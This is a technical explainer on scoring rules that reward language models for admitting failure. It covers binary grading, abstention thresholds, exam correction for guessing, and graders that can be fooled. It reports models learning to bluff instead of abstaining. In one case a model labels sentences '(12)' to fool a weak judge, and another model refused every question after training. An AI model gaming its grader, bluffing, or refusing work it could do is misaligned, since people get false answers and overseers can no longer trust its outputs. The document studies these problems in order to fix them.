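# Scoring rules that make it pay for a language model to admit failure

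## Why right-or-wrong grading pays a model to guess

A scoring rule assigns a number to each of a language model's responses. In training, that number is a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. In testing, the numbers add up to a benchmark result, which helps a company decide which model to release and which methods to keep. Most popular benchmarks, and many training rewards, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. A wrong answer then scores the same as admitting that the model could not do the task, so the model loses nothing by bluffing. Researchers have therefore looked for incentive-compatible scoring rules, under which honest behaviour gets the highest expected score. Under these rules, a model does best by answering when it is likely to be right and admitting failure when it is not.

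In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several responses to a prompt, a program checks each one, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the responses that passed. The program may compare a number with a reference answer or run tests on code. No person has to read the responses, which is a large part of the method's appeal for mathematics and programming.

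Binary grading gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. A model abstains when it declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". An admission of failure, such as "I could not make the tests pass", scores the same as an abstention. The correctness probability, q, is the chance that the model's best answer to a given question is right. It depends on both the model and the question, so one model may have q = 0.95 and another q = 0.02 on the same question.

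### A guess earns q, an abstention earns 0

Under binary grading the expected scores are:

- answering: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q
- abstaining: 0

Since q is never below 0, abstaining never has a higher expected score than answering, and it has a lower one whenever the answer has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove this more generally in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They show that abstaining is never among the best responses, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers the grader will accept. Their proof assumes a finite list of plausible responses, at least one of them correct. The probabilities of being right then sum to at least 1, so some answer on the list has q above 0. If the question has no correct answer, q is 0 and a guess only ties with abstaining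 (own remark), so binary grading still gives no reason to abstain.

Guessing can raise a model's score even when q is small. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI post that accompanied the preprint of the same work, gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday and answers "September 10", with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, the guessing model would score about 10 points and give about 3,640 false dates, but it would still rank above a model that abstained every time and scored zero (own arithmetic).

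The same calculation applies to a coding task. Suppose a model must repair a fault in a program, hidden tests decide whether the repair works, and the model's best patch has a 5% chance of passing. Submitting the patch earns an expected score of 0.05, while reporting that it could not find the fault earns 0. A bad patch is worse for the person who asked than an admission of failure, because somebody has to review it and perhaps undo it later, but the score does not reflect this. SWE-bench, an influential benchmark of 2,294 problems from software projects on GitHub, is graded this way. Kalai and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish a wrong patch from a response that indicates uncertainty.

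In some coding tasks, a bluff can be certain to earn a reward. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a model reads a Python function and answers either BUGGY, with an input on which the function fails, or CORRECT. Tests can confirm the first answer but not the second, because a faulty function can pass every test it is given. If the reward relies on tests to check CORRECT, that answer is always rewarded on faulty functions whose bugs the tests miss, while an honest attempt is rewarded only if the model finds a working counterexample.

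### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards in mid-2025 and the ten benchmarks behind them, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice exams), a set of competition mathematics problems, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale, but it probably still favors guessing. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" can score lower than a made-up answer.

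Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual rate of being correct. Reporting it does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence in each answer, and get a calibration error of zero.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. Some less prominent tests list "cannot be determined" as the right answer to certain questions. OpenAI argues that a few such tests make little difference while hundreds of accuracy tests reward guessing.

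The same post shows what accuracy does not measure by comparing two small OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| 2025 results on SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini (listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini) | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini. It answered 51 percentage points more of the questions, with 2 points more correct answers and 49 points more errors (own arithmetic). The two models differ in more than their readiness to guess, so these figures alone don't show whether o4-mini also knew more. Kalai and colleagues later ran both models again and got slightly different numbers, with accuracies of 16.0% for GPT-5-mini and 20.6% for o4-mini. They then stated in the prompt that only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini's abstentions dropped from 63.2%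 to 1.5%, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2%, which shows that o4-mini's earlier lead had come from guessing.

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. They compare producing valid statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid, and prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on the sorting task, less two correction terms. One is for miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small, and the other is for the ratio of valid to false responses, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong. Sorting is easy and errors are rare when the text contains a pattern, as with spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one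 it hasn't seen. In a simplified setting, the rate of false answers about such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, one should expect false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. This holds even if the text is free of errors and contains examples of "I don't know". The scoring rule matters in later training, which is supposed to remove these errors.

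### Choosing a guesser and training one

The incentive explanation makes two separate claims. The first is that developers who compare models by accuracy will tend to keep the ones that guess. The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is the same except that it guesses when unsure, and it scores higher on almost every leaderboard. The same pressure applies to methods. A consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on four frontier models reduced errors but lowered the accuracy of all four. The proof and the audit provide most of the support this claim needs, though developers can clearly resist the pressure, since OpenAI did release GPT-5-mini.

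The other claim is that training with binary reward makes a given model guess more than it did before. A benchmark that nobody trains on cannot have this effect, and OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The claim about training needs its own mechanism and evidence.

The mechanism is easiest to see in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RLVR algorithm. It samples a group of responses to one question and computes an advantage for each: the response's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose a correct answer is rewarded with 1 and any other response with 0, and a group of eight contains one correct answer, four wrong answers and three abstentions. The mean reward is 1/8, so before the division the correct answer gets +7/8 and each of the other seven gets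 −1/8. The five attempts total +3/8 and the three abstentions −3/8, so the step moves the model from abstaining towards attempting (own arithmetic). Bottman and Oblomkov derive a general formula for the expected advantage. If k of the n responses abstain and each attempt has probability q of being correct, the same rewards give kq/n to an attempt and −(n − k)q/n to an abstention. In any group with both attempts and abstentions, the expected advantage of abstaining is therefore negative whenever q is above 0.

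If every response in the group fails, however, all the rewards are 0 and so are all the advantages, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out. When a model never gets a question right, binary reward pushes it neither towards guessing nor towards refusing. So if the model stops refusing such questions, the habit of guessing must have spread from questions where guesses sometimes earned a reward.

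Experiments suggest that guessing learned under right-or-wrong grading spreads to questions that have no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They instructed the models in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. A correct answer earned 1, while errors and refusals both earned 0. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as problems with a key fact deleted. Refusals fell for all four models on all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, went from refusing 30% of unanswerable word problems to refusing 8%, and most of the other rates ended near zero.

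In a second set of runs, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. The same model then refused to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions unlike anything in its training. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, was 85%, compared with 90% when trained without the unanswerable problems. The smallest model's refusal rate on the unanswerable word problems rose only from 0% to 4%.

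This is good evidence, with two reservations. The models refused only 20% of the time or less on average at the start, so their refusal rates had little room to fall. The test also counted a refusal only if the exact words "I don't know." appeared in the answer box, so a response that expressed doubt elsewhere would count as a bluff.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner before-and-after comparison in *KARL*, because they used plain binary reward as a baseline for their own method. They trained two models with GRPO on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, and used another language model to judge the answers. With the binary reward, abstention fell to zero early in training.

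| NaturalQuestions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| after binary reward | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| after binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |

Qwen's results match what the incentive explanation predicts, with its lost abstentions replaced by 14.0 points of correct answers and 18.5 points of errors (own arithmetic). Llama's errors fell, because it had hardly abstained before and its accuracy rose by more than its abstentions dropped. So binary reward does not always produce more false answers, but it removed the abstentions in both models, here and on three other test sets. When Gao and colleagues kept the algorithm and the data but ranked an abstention above an error, abstention rose to 53.6% for Llama and 83.0% for Qwen, which ties the effect to the reward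 values. Reinforcement learning is not the only cause, though, since ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, with no reward, also brought abstention to zero in both models.

Evidence from larger models is consistent with this but weaker. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) explicitly told frontier models that they could abstain and warned them of severe penalties for errors. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of their answers wrong. Frontier models go through many kinds of training, so this kind of result can't show that the reward caused the behavior.

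Overconfidence is a related symptom, but the reward may not be its only cause. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that GRPO with a correctness-only reward made Qwen3-8B more accurate and more confident, but worse calibrated. One measure of calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on a set of competition mathematics problems. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict the outcomes of gene-editing experiments as probabilities. Instead of binary grading, they used the log-likelihood of the observed outcome as the reward, which favours honest probabilities. GRPO still produced a badly overconfident model, with an average gap of 0.29 between predicted and actual frequencies. Two other algorithms, and GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, kept the gap at 0.04 or less with almost the same accuracy. Some of the overconfidence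 after GRPO may therefore come from the algorithm. The lost refusals in Shi and colleagues' experiment need another explanation, because that experiment used PPO (proximal policy optimization), one of the two algorithms that did not cause overconfidence.

A model trained this way may still distinguish true cases from false ones internally after it stops reporting the difference. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on a logic task where they deliberately rewarded one verdict without checking it. In ten runs, the model ended up giving that verdict almost everywhere, including where it was false. Before training, they had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. After training, the same probe still ranked true cases above false ones 92 to 99% of the time across the ten resulting models. The evidence is limited to one task and one small model, because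 all ten runs started from the same 3-billion-parameter model.

### Objections to the incentive explanation

Some researchers hold that hallucination is inevitable whatever the incentives. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list misaligned evaluation as only one of four causes, next to flawed data, a trade-off between creativity and factuality, and the limits of computation. For their central theorem, they list all computable models and all inputs, then define a set of true answers that differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's on the second, and so on, so that every model is wrong somewhere. OpenAI argues that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain. The theorem does not really refute this, because it counts "I don't know" as a hallucination too, and so shows only that no model can be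 right about everything. But a model that abstains on every question is useless, and one that abstains at the right moments needs some estimate of q, which no scoring rule can supply by itself.

Better models won't eliminate the problem, because some questions have no available answer, and scoring by accuracy gives even a more capable model no credit for admitting that. A model that was always right would never have to admit anything, and search tools and larger models do raise accuracy. OpenAI says some models come close to 100% on simple tests, but those gains don't help with questions that have no available answer.

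The strongest objection to replacing binary reward in training is that it is good at raising accuracy. It gave the highest accuracy of any method that Gao and colleagues tried on NaturalQuestions. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* explains part of the reason. It studies reasoning under a hard length limit, where a model can avoid a wrong answer by running out of room and submitting nothing. If errors carry a penalty, a group of responses with some wrong answers, some non-submissions and no correct answer pushes the model towards not submitting, which leaves it fewer chances to find a solution. Binary reward scores all of those responses the same, so the group doesn't push the model either way. In the paper's comparison, the penalty led to more truncated responses and fewer correct submissions. The paper proposes training for correctness alone, then using a separate calibration step to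 decide which answers to withhold.

Teaching the model itself to abstain after binary-reward training is harder. Gao and colleagues first trained a model with a purely binary reward, then rewarded it for abstaining on questions it could not answer. The abstention rate stayed at 0.0% because the model had stopped abstaining by the second stage, so there were no abstentions for the new reward to reinforce.

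## Choosing the reward for an admission and the penalty for an error

Binary grading encourages guessing because it gives an abstention and an error the same score. A three-way reward separates them by giving C for a correct answer, A for an abstention and W for a wrong answer. From these three numbers, a designer can easily calculate when a model does better by answering.

### The threshold

If the model's best answer has probability q of being correct, the expected scores are:

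- answering: qC + (1 − q)W
- abstaining: A

The first line equals W + q(C − W). As long as a correct answer earns more than a wrong one, answering therefore has the higher expected score when

q > (A − W) / (C − W).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t (own derivation). It lies strictly between 0 and 1 whenever a correct answer scores more than an abstention and an abstention scores more than an error. Under binary grading, A and W are both 0, so t is 0 and any chance of being right justifies a guess. If "I don't know" earns full marks, t is 1 and a model gains nothing by answering, even when it is certain. The formula assumes that the grader marks every answer correctly. If the grader sometimes passes wrong answers, guessing becomes worthwhile at a lower q.

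For a rational agent, meaning here one that knows q and maximizes its expected score, the choice between answering and abstaining depends on the three rewards only through t. Multiplying all three by the same positive number doesn't change t, because its numerator and denominator scale by the same factor. Adding a constant to all three doesn't change t either, because the constant cancels. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 therefore lead to the same decisions as rewards of 10, 5 and 0.

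By the same algebra, answering instead of abstaining changes the expected score by (C − W)(q − t), so a bad decision about whether to answer loses few points when q is close to t. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for an error, t is 0.75. A model that answers at q = 0.7 loses 0.2 points on average compared with abstaining, while one that answers at q = 0.1 loses 2.6 (own arithmetic).

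### A penalty and an abstention reward are interchangeable

Mohamadi, Wang and Li, in *Honesty over Accuracy*, give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error. Putting these values into the formula gives

t = λ / (1 + λ), or equivalently λ = t / (1 − t).

A designer can get the same threshold without negative scores by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Kalai and colleagues convert this scale into the penalty scale by subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t. They use the abstention reward in their experiments because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

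| Correct / abstain / wrong | Threshold t | Equivalent penalty λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 / −0.25 / −1 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 / 0.3 / −1 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| 1 / 0 / −3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 1 / 0.75 / 0 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 1 / 0 / −9 | 0.9 | 9 |

The rows with −0.25 and 0.3 use reward values from *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, for which Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with several abstention rewards. The thresholds in those rows were calculated for this report.

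An early version of the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* pairs a confidence threshold of t = 0.75 with a penalty of 2. The correct penalty is 3, as in the *Nature* article. A penalty of 2 gives a threshold of 2/3, so a model that followed an instruction to answer only when more than 75% confident would lose points by abstaining when its confidence was between 67% and 75%. The penalty λ must rise steeply as t approaches 1, from 9 at t = 0.9 to 99 at t = 0.99.

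### When an admission is neither punished nor favoured

The expected score for answering depends on q, so a fixed reward for admitting failure can equal it only at one point, q = t. Admitting failure has the higher expected score when q is below t, and answering does when q is above t. If t matches the real harm from errors and non-answers, the rule gives admissions the higher expected score exactly where they are the better response, so it is not biased for or against them.

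The sign of the abstention reward therefore does not determine whether abstaining is the better choice. If an error earns −1, abstaining for a reward of −0.25 is better than answering whenever q is below 0.375. Under binary grading, abstaining for a reward of 0 is worse than answering for every q above 0.

Suppose a model's probability of answering correctly, q, is 0.9 on half of its questions and 0.2 on the other half. With an error penalty of λ = 3, it averages −0.8 points per question by always answering, 0 by always abstaining, and 0.3 by answering only the easier half. Under binary grading, always answering would earn 0.55 and answering only the easier half would earn 0.45 (own arithmetic).

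### Chow's rule

The threshold predates language models and comes from pattern recognition, where a classifier assigns an input to one of several classes. Some classifiers have a "reject option", which lets them decline to classify an input and pass it to a person or a slower method. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits that paper with the cost-based model that researchers still use.

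In the usual form of classification with rejection, a correct classification has a cost of 0, an error has a cost of 1 and a rejection has a cost of d, somewhere in between. The classifier should name the most probable class only if its probability is above 1 − d. This is the same threshold with costs in place of rewards, and a penalty of λ corresponds to d = 1/(1 + λ) (own derivation). As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a classifier does not need exact probabilities to follow the rule. If d is 0.2, it only has to determine whether the probability is above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Likewise, a language model only has to determine whether its probability of being correct is above t.

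Chow also related the error rate to the rejection rate, and the two are linked through the threshold t. Raising t slightly turns answers with q close to t into abstentions, and a share 1 − t of those answers would have been wrong. Around t = 0.75, every 100 additional abstentions remove about 25 errors and 75 correct answers (own derivation). Around t = 0.9, they remove about 10 errors and 90 correct answers. A high threshold makes sense only when errors are harmful enough to justify losing that many correct answers.

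The simple form of the rule uses a single threshold, which *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) notes treats all errors as equally bad and all rejections as equally bad. The paper derives separate thresholds for cases where they differ. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for rejecting vary from one input to the next, so a language model could face a different threshold on a medical question than on a trivia question.

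The rule also depends on good estimates of the probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead. If a language model estimates q at 0.8 when it is really 0.6, it will answer under a threshold of 0.75, although abstaining would score higher on average.

### Getting the threshold from real costs

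OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague, and it implies only that t is somewhere between 0 and 1. To choose a value, a designer has to estimate how much better or worse each outcome is for the person who asked. The threshold formula then gives

λ = (A − W) / (C − A),

where the three letters now stand for the real value of each outcome (own derivation). The numerator is the harm of getting a wrong answer instead of an admission. The denominator is the benefit of getting a correct answer instead of an admission.

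Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug and measures each outcome in minutes of work. A correct patch takes 10 minutes to review. If the model admits failure, the programmer needs 60 minutes to fix the bug. A wrong patch that passes review takes 210 minutes, including the time to trace the damage, undo it and fix the bug. An error is therefore 150 minutes worse than an admission, and a correct patch is 50 minutes better, so λ is 150/50 = 3 and t is 0.75.

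Suppose instead that a reliable set of tests exposes a wrong patch during the 10-minute review. The programmer loses those 10 minutes and then makes the repair, for a total of 70 minutes. The penalty falls to 10/50 = 0.2 and the threshold to about 0.17 (own arithmetic), so the model should submit a patch even if it will probably fail, as long as its chance of being right is above that threshold. A wrong patch does less harm when tests catch it quickly, and a penalty set without accounting for this would make the model too cautious.

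*Honesty over Accuracy* likewise uses λ to account for both the consequences of an error and the effort of checking an answer, which takes anywhere from milliseconds for trivia to hours for a formal proof. It suggests λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, where the model should answer only if it is at least about 99% sure. These values are illustrations, and the paper says to choose λ in practice by comparing error rates, abstention rates and rewards on a development set. Considering the consequences of an error and the effort of checking first at least tells the designer what to aim for in that comparison.

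A single penalty can cover errors that differ greatly in harm. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit, and that overstating the limit on a capacity sign is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. If the errors on a task vary in severity, W should be the average value of the errors the model would make (own remark). Kalai and colleagues also discuss a "net score" that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. This sets the threshold for answering at 50% on every question, which they consider better than 0% but not right for every use.

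Choosing t requires estimating the harm from a non-answer as carefully as the harm from an error. If the person has nowhere else to turn, an admission may leave them almost as badly off as a wrong answer, so t should be low. It should be high if they can consult an expert at little cost, because an admission then does them very little harm.

### What exams do about guessing

Exam designers faced the same problem when multiple-choice tests became common. Their usual remedy was formula scoring, which Frary (1988) explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*. On questions with k options, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) of a point, and an omitted question scores zero. VoxEU's *Precision versus bias* lists tests that have deducted marks for errors, including Turkish and Finnish university entrance exams and, until recently, the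 American SAT.

The formula assumes that a student either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A student who guesses blindly on 40 four-option questions can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0. The penalty thus cancels the average gain from blind guessing, but not the gain from guessing after ruling out some options. With λ = 1/(k − 1), the threshold is 1/k, or 0.25 on a four-option test (own derivation). Frary describes a student who can rule out one wrong option on each of 15 such questions. Guessing among the other three should produce 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones, for a gain of 1⅔ points.

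This makes formula scoring a weak template for training honest admissions. A language model with a 30% chance of being right on a four-option question still scores best on average by answering, although 70% of such answers are wrong. On open-ended questions the penalty almost disappears. For a birthday, with 365 possible dates, the same reasoning would set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1/364 of a point (own arithmetic). Formula scoring is meant to remove the points that luck adds to an exam score, but people who rely on a model's answers also bear the consequences of its errors.

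Exam boards also learned that instructions have to agree with the scoring. For years, many told students not to guess when unsure. According to Frary, the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that students who ignored this advice were likely to score higher than equally able students who followed it. Later instructions encouraged students to guess whenever they could rule out an option. *To Guess or Not to Guess* shows that under these formulas, answering never lowers a student's expected score compared with omitting. The exception Frary mentions is a student with false beliefs, who may rule out the right option and so do worse than chance.

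When nobody omits a question, a penalty doesn't change the ranking, because every student's formula score is the same linear function of the number of right answers. Likewise, if no language model on a benchmark ever abstains, adding a penalty lowers all the models' scores but leaves their order unchanged (own remark).

### How people respond to penalties

Penalties and abstention rewards are equivalent only when the expected score is all that matters. Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2013) showed that the equivalence fails for risk-averse students, who will give up some expected score to avoid a gamble. For example, suppose t is 0.75 and a student values a score of x at −e^(−x), a common way to represent risk aversion. If an omission earns 0.75 and an error earns 0, the student should answer only when q is above about 0.83. If an omission earns 0 and an error loses 3 points, the required probability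 rises to about 0.97, because the gap between the best and worst outcomes has grown from 1 point to 4 (own arithmetic).

Espinosa and Gardeazabal also ran a field experiment with students taking multiple-choice exams, and the differences they found between the two scoring rules fit this explanation. An earlier version of the work, *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules*, reports that the number of questions students skipped varied with their knowledge and gender as well as with the rule. It also shows how to adjust the two rules so that they stay equivalent for risk-averse students.

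Students can miss out on marks by being too cautious. Frary reports several studies in which students went back to questions they had omitted and did better than chance on them. Angoff and Schrader found no such effect in a large study, though a later reanalysis found it in one phase of their data. Students who do better than chance on omitted questions have underestimated q, whereas models trained with binary reward tend to overestimate it.

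*Evidence of gender bias in True-False-Abstain medical examinations* examined 15 exams chosen for their large gender gaps, so its figures don't measure how common such gaps are. In those exams, women abstained 3% more than men and gave 3% fewer correct answers, with no significant difference in wrong answers. In *Hit or Miss?*, Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022) found that women and high-ability candidates taking the Turkish university entrance exam were more risk-averse, but that this had only a small effect on scores. They concluded that the gain in accuracy from penalties justified using them. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* found no gender bias in its own exams.

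Researchers disagree about how large the penalty for a wrong exam answer should be. Budescu and Bo (2015) combined a statistical model of test answers with prospect theory, in which people feel losses more strongly than gains, and concluded that any penalty harms both the students and the people who set the test. The simulations in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* favour a fairly high penalty, because the disadvantage to risk-averse students is small compared with the measurement error that guessing would add. Direr finds in *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice tests* that the best mark for a skipped question is positive on short tests and negative on long ones.

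All of this work is about measuring a student's ability, so its recommended penalties do not carry over to a model whose errors harm someone. Risk aversion is also less of a concern in training, because reinforcement learning raises the average reward. In principle, the two scales should therefore lead to the same behavior, although the way GRPO normalizes rewards can distort the penalty. The wording could matter more when a prompt describes the scoring to a finished model, which might respond to losses much as people do. Kalai and colleagues compared the two wordings in a small test and found similar performance.

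### The effect on effort

So far q has been fixed, but a model can often raise it by working longer, trying another method or checking its steps. A reward for abstaining changes how much that work adds to the model's expected score. On the scale 1/t/0, a model scores t if it abstains and q on average if it answers, so its best expected score is the larger of t and q. Suppose further work would raise q from 0.2 to 0.6.

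| Threshold t | Best payoff at q = 0.2 | Best payoff at q = 0.6 | Gain from the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

At t = 0.75, the model earns as much reward by giving up immediately as by trying (own derivation). If longer responses are penalized at all, it earns more by giving up. The rule gives "I tried everything and failed" the same reward as "I didn't try" because it scores only the final response.

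A high threshold gives a model no reward for raising its chance of being right from 0.2 to 0.6. This is partly as it should be, because if the threshold reflects the real consequences of an error, the person asking is still better off with an admission than with an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. In training, however, that progress may be a necessary step on the way to 0.9. *Honesty over Accuracy* recommends low penalties for tasks where exploration matters, and lists a penalty for unnecessary abstention as future work.

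The loss of incentive is smaller when the model can check whether its work succeeded. Suppose the work has a 50% chance of producing a solution the model can verify, and otherwise leaves q at 0.2. The average q afterwards is again 0.6, but the model can now answer if it has the solution and abstain if it does not. At t = 0.75 its expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, which is 0.125 more than it would get by abstaining without doing the work (own derivation).

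For the same reason, a three-way reward makes checking worthwhile. Suppose a model has an answer with q = 0.6 and can run a check that reveals whether the answer is right but cannot improve it. Under binary grading, the check doesn't raise the expected reward, since the model should submit the answer either way. At t = 0.75, the model can submit the answer if it is right and admit failure if it is wrong, so the check raises the expected reward from 0.75 to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 (own derivation). A higher threshold therefore shifts the incentive from improving weak answers towards finding out which answers are good.

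The size of the rewards also affects how strongly training encourages effort. Moving from the scale 1/t/0 to the scale 1/0/−λ leaves the threshold for answering unchanged but multiplies every gain by 1 + λ. With t = 0.5, raising q from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 0.1 to the expected reward on the first scale and 0.2 on the second. If the training also subtracts 0.15 for the extra length, the work raises the expected reward on the second scale but lowers it on the first (own arithmetic). The designer can remove this difference by multiplying the length penalty by 1 + λ as well. If the work leaves q below t, its gain is zero on both scales, so no rescaling will encourage it.

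The results of Jha and colleagues are consistent with this concern, though they did not measure effort. They trained their two models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.3 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error, which puts the threshold at 0.65. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite-3.3-2B answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen-3-4B 67.5%. After training, Granite abstained on every question. Qwen abstained on 41%, answered 48% correctly and got 10.3% wrong.

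Granite would have averaged about −0.06 per question by answering everything at its original accuracy, so it clearly scored better by refusing everything for 0.3. Qwen would have averaged 0.35 by always answering, and its mixture of answers and abstentions averaged about 0.50 (own arithmetic). The comparison uses only about 100 test questions and two models that differ in more than accuracy. Granite also refused more often than the threshold alone would predict. A model that is right 47% of the time probably has some questions on which q is above 0.65, and it would have scored higher by answering those.

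## Allowing for graders that can be fooled and tasks that cannot be done

The threshold λ/(1 + λ), which is also the starting point of *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), assumes a grader that makes no mistakes. But tests miss bugs, and a language model that judges free text can overlook a false claim or reject a true one. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report released with that model, people checked factual claims that a language model had graded and agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI looked into the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, so the human checkers made mistakes too.

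### How grading errors move the threshold

Suppose the grader passes wrong answers at rate e and fails correct ones at rate d. On the 1/t/0 scale, a response that passes earns 1, an abstention earns t and a response that fails earns 0. The expected rewards are:

- answering: q(1 − d) + (1 − q)e = e + q(1 − d − e)
- abstaining: t

As long as the grader passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, answering has the higher expected reward when

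q > (t − e) / (1 − d − e).

With t = 0.75, e = 0.2 and d = 0, this comes to 0.55/0.8, or about 0.69. The model then does better by answering when q is between 0.69 and 0.75, even though the designer wanted it to abstain in that range. The table gives the effective threshold for other graders, with t still at 0.75 (own derivation).

| Wrong answers passed (e) | Correct answers failed (d) | Effective threshold |
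|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.94 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

A grader that fails correct answers makes the model too cautious, and at a high t this effect is the larger of the two. If the grader fails more than a quarter of correct answers and passes no wrong ones, even a model that is certain of its answer scores higher by abstaining. A judge that fails unusual but valid proofs could therefore teach a model to refuse problems it can solve. The two kinds of error can also cancel out, as in the last row.

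A designer who knows both rates, d and e, can restore the intended threshold by scoring an abstention at e + t(1 − d − e). In the example with e = 0.2, this score is 0.8 instead of 0.75, which corresponds to an error penalty of λ = 4 instead of 3 (own derivation).

The value of e changes during training, because training makes any response that passes more likely, including wrong answers that the grader misses. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to write sentences with a set number of words. A weaker model that was bad at counting judged the results. The model being trained learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words, and the judge became worse at detecting violations as training went on. An estimate of e from the model's ordinary mistakes before training would have been too low by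 the end. To keep the correction accurate, a designer would have to measure e again during training, using the model's current answers and a more reliable checker.

### Why a larger reward for admitting failure cannot beat a good exploit

If the model cannot do a task, q is 0 and a bluff has an expected reward of e. Admitting failure is better only if its reward is greater than e. Under binary grading that reward is 0, so any grader that sometimes passes a wrong answer rewards bluffing over admitting failure on impossible tasks.

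In GRPO, a group in which every response fails has no effect on the model. But if e, the chance that a bluff passes the grader, is 0.2, a group of eight bluffs has an 83% chance of containing at least one that passes (own arithmetic), and the update then makes that bluff more likely.

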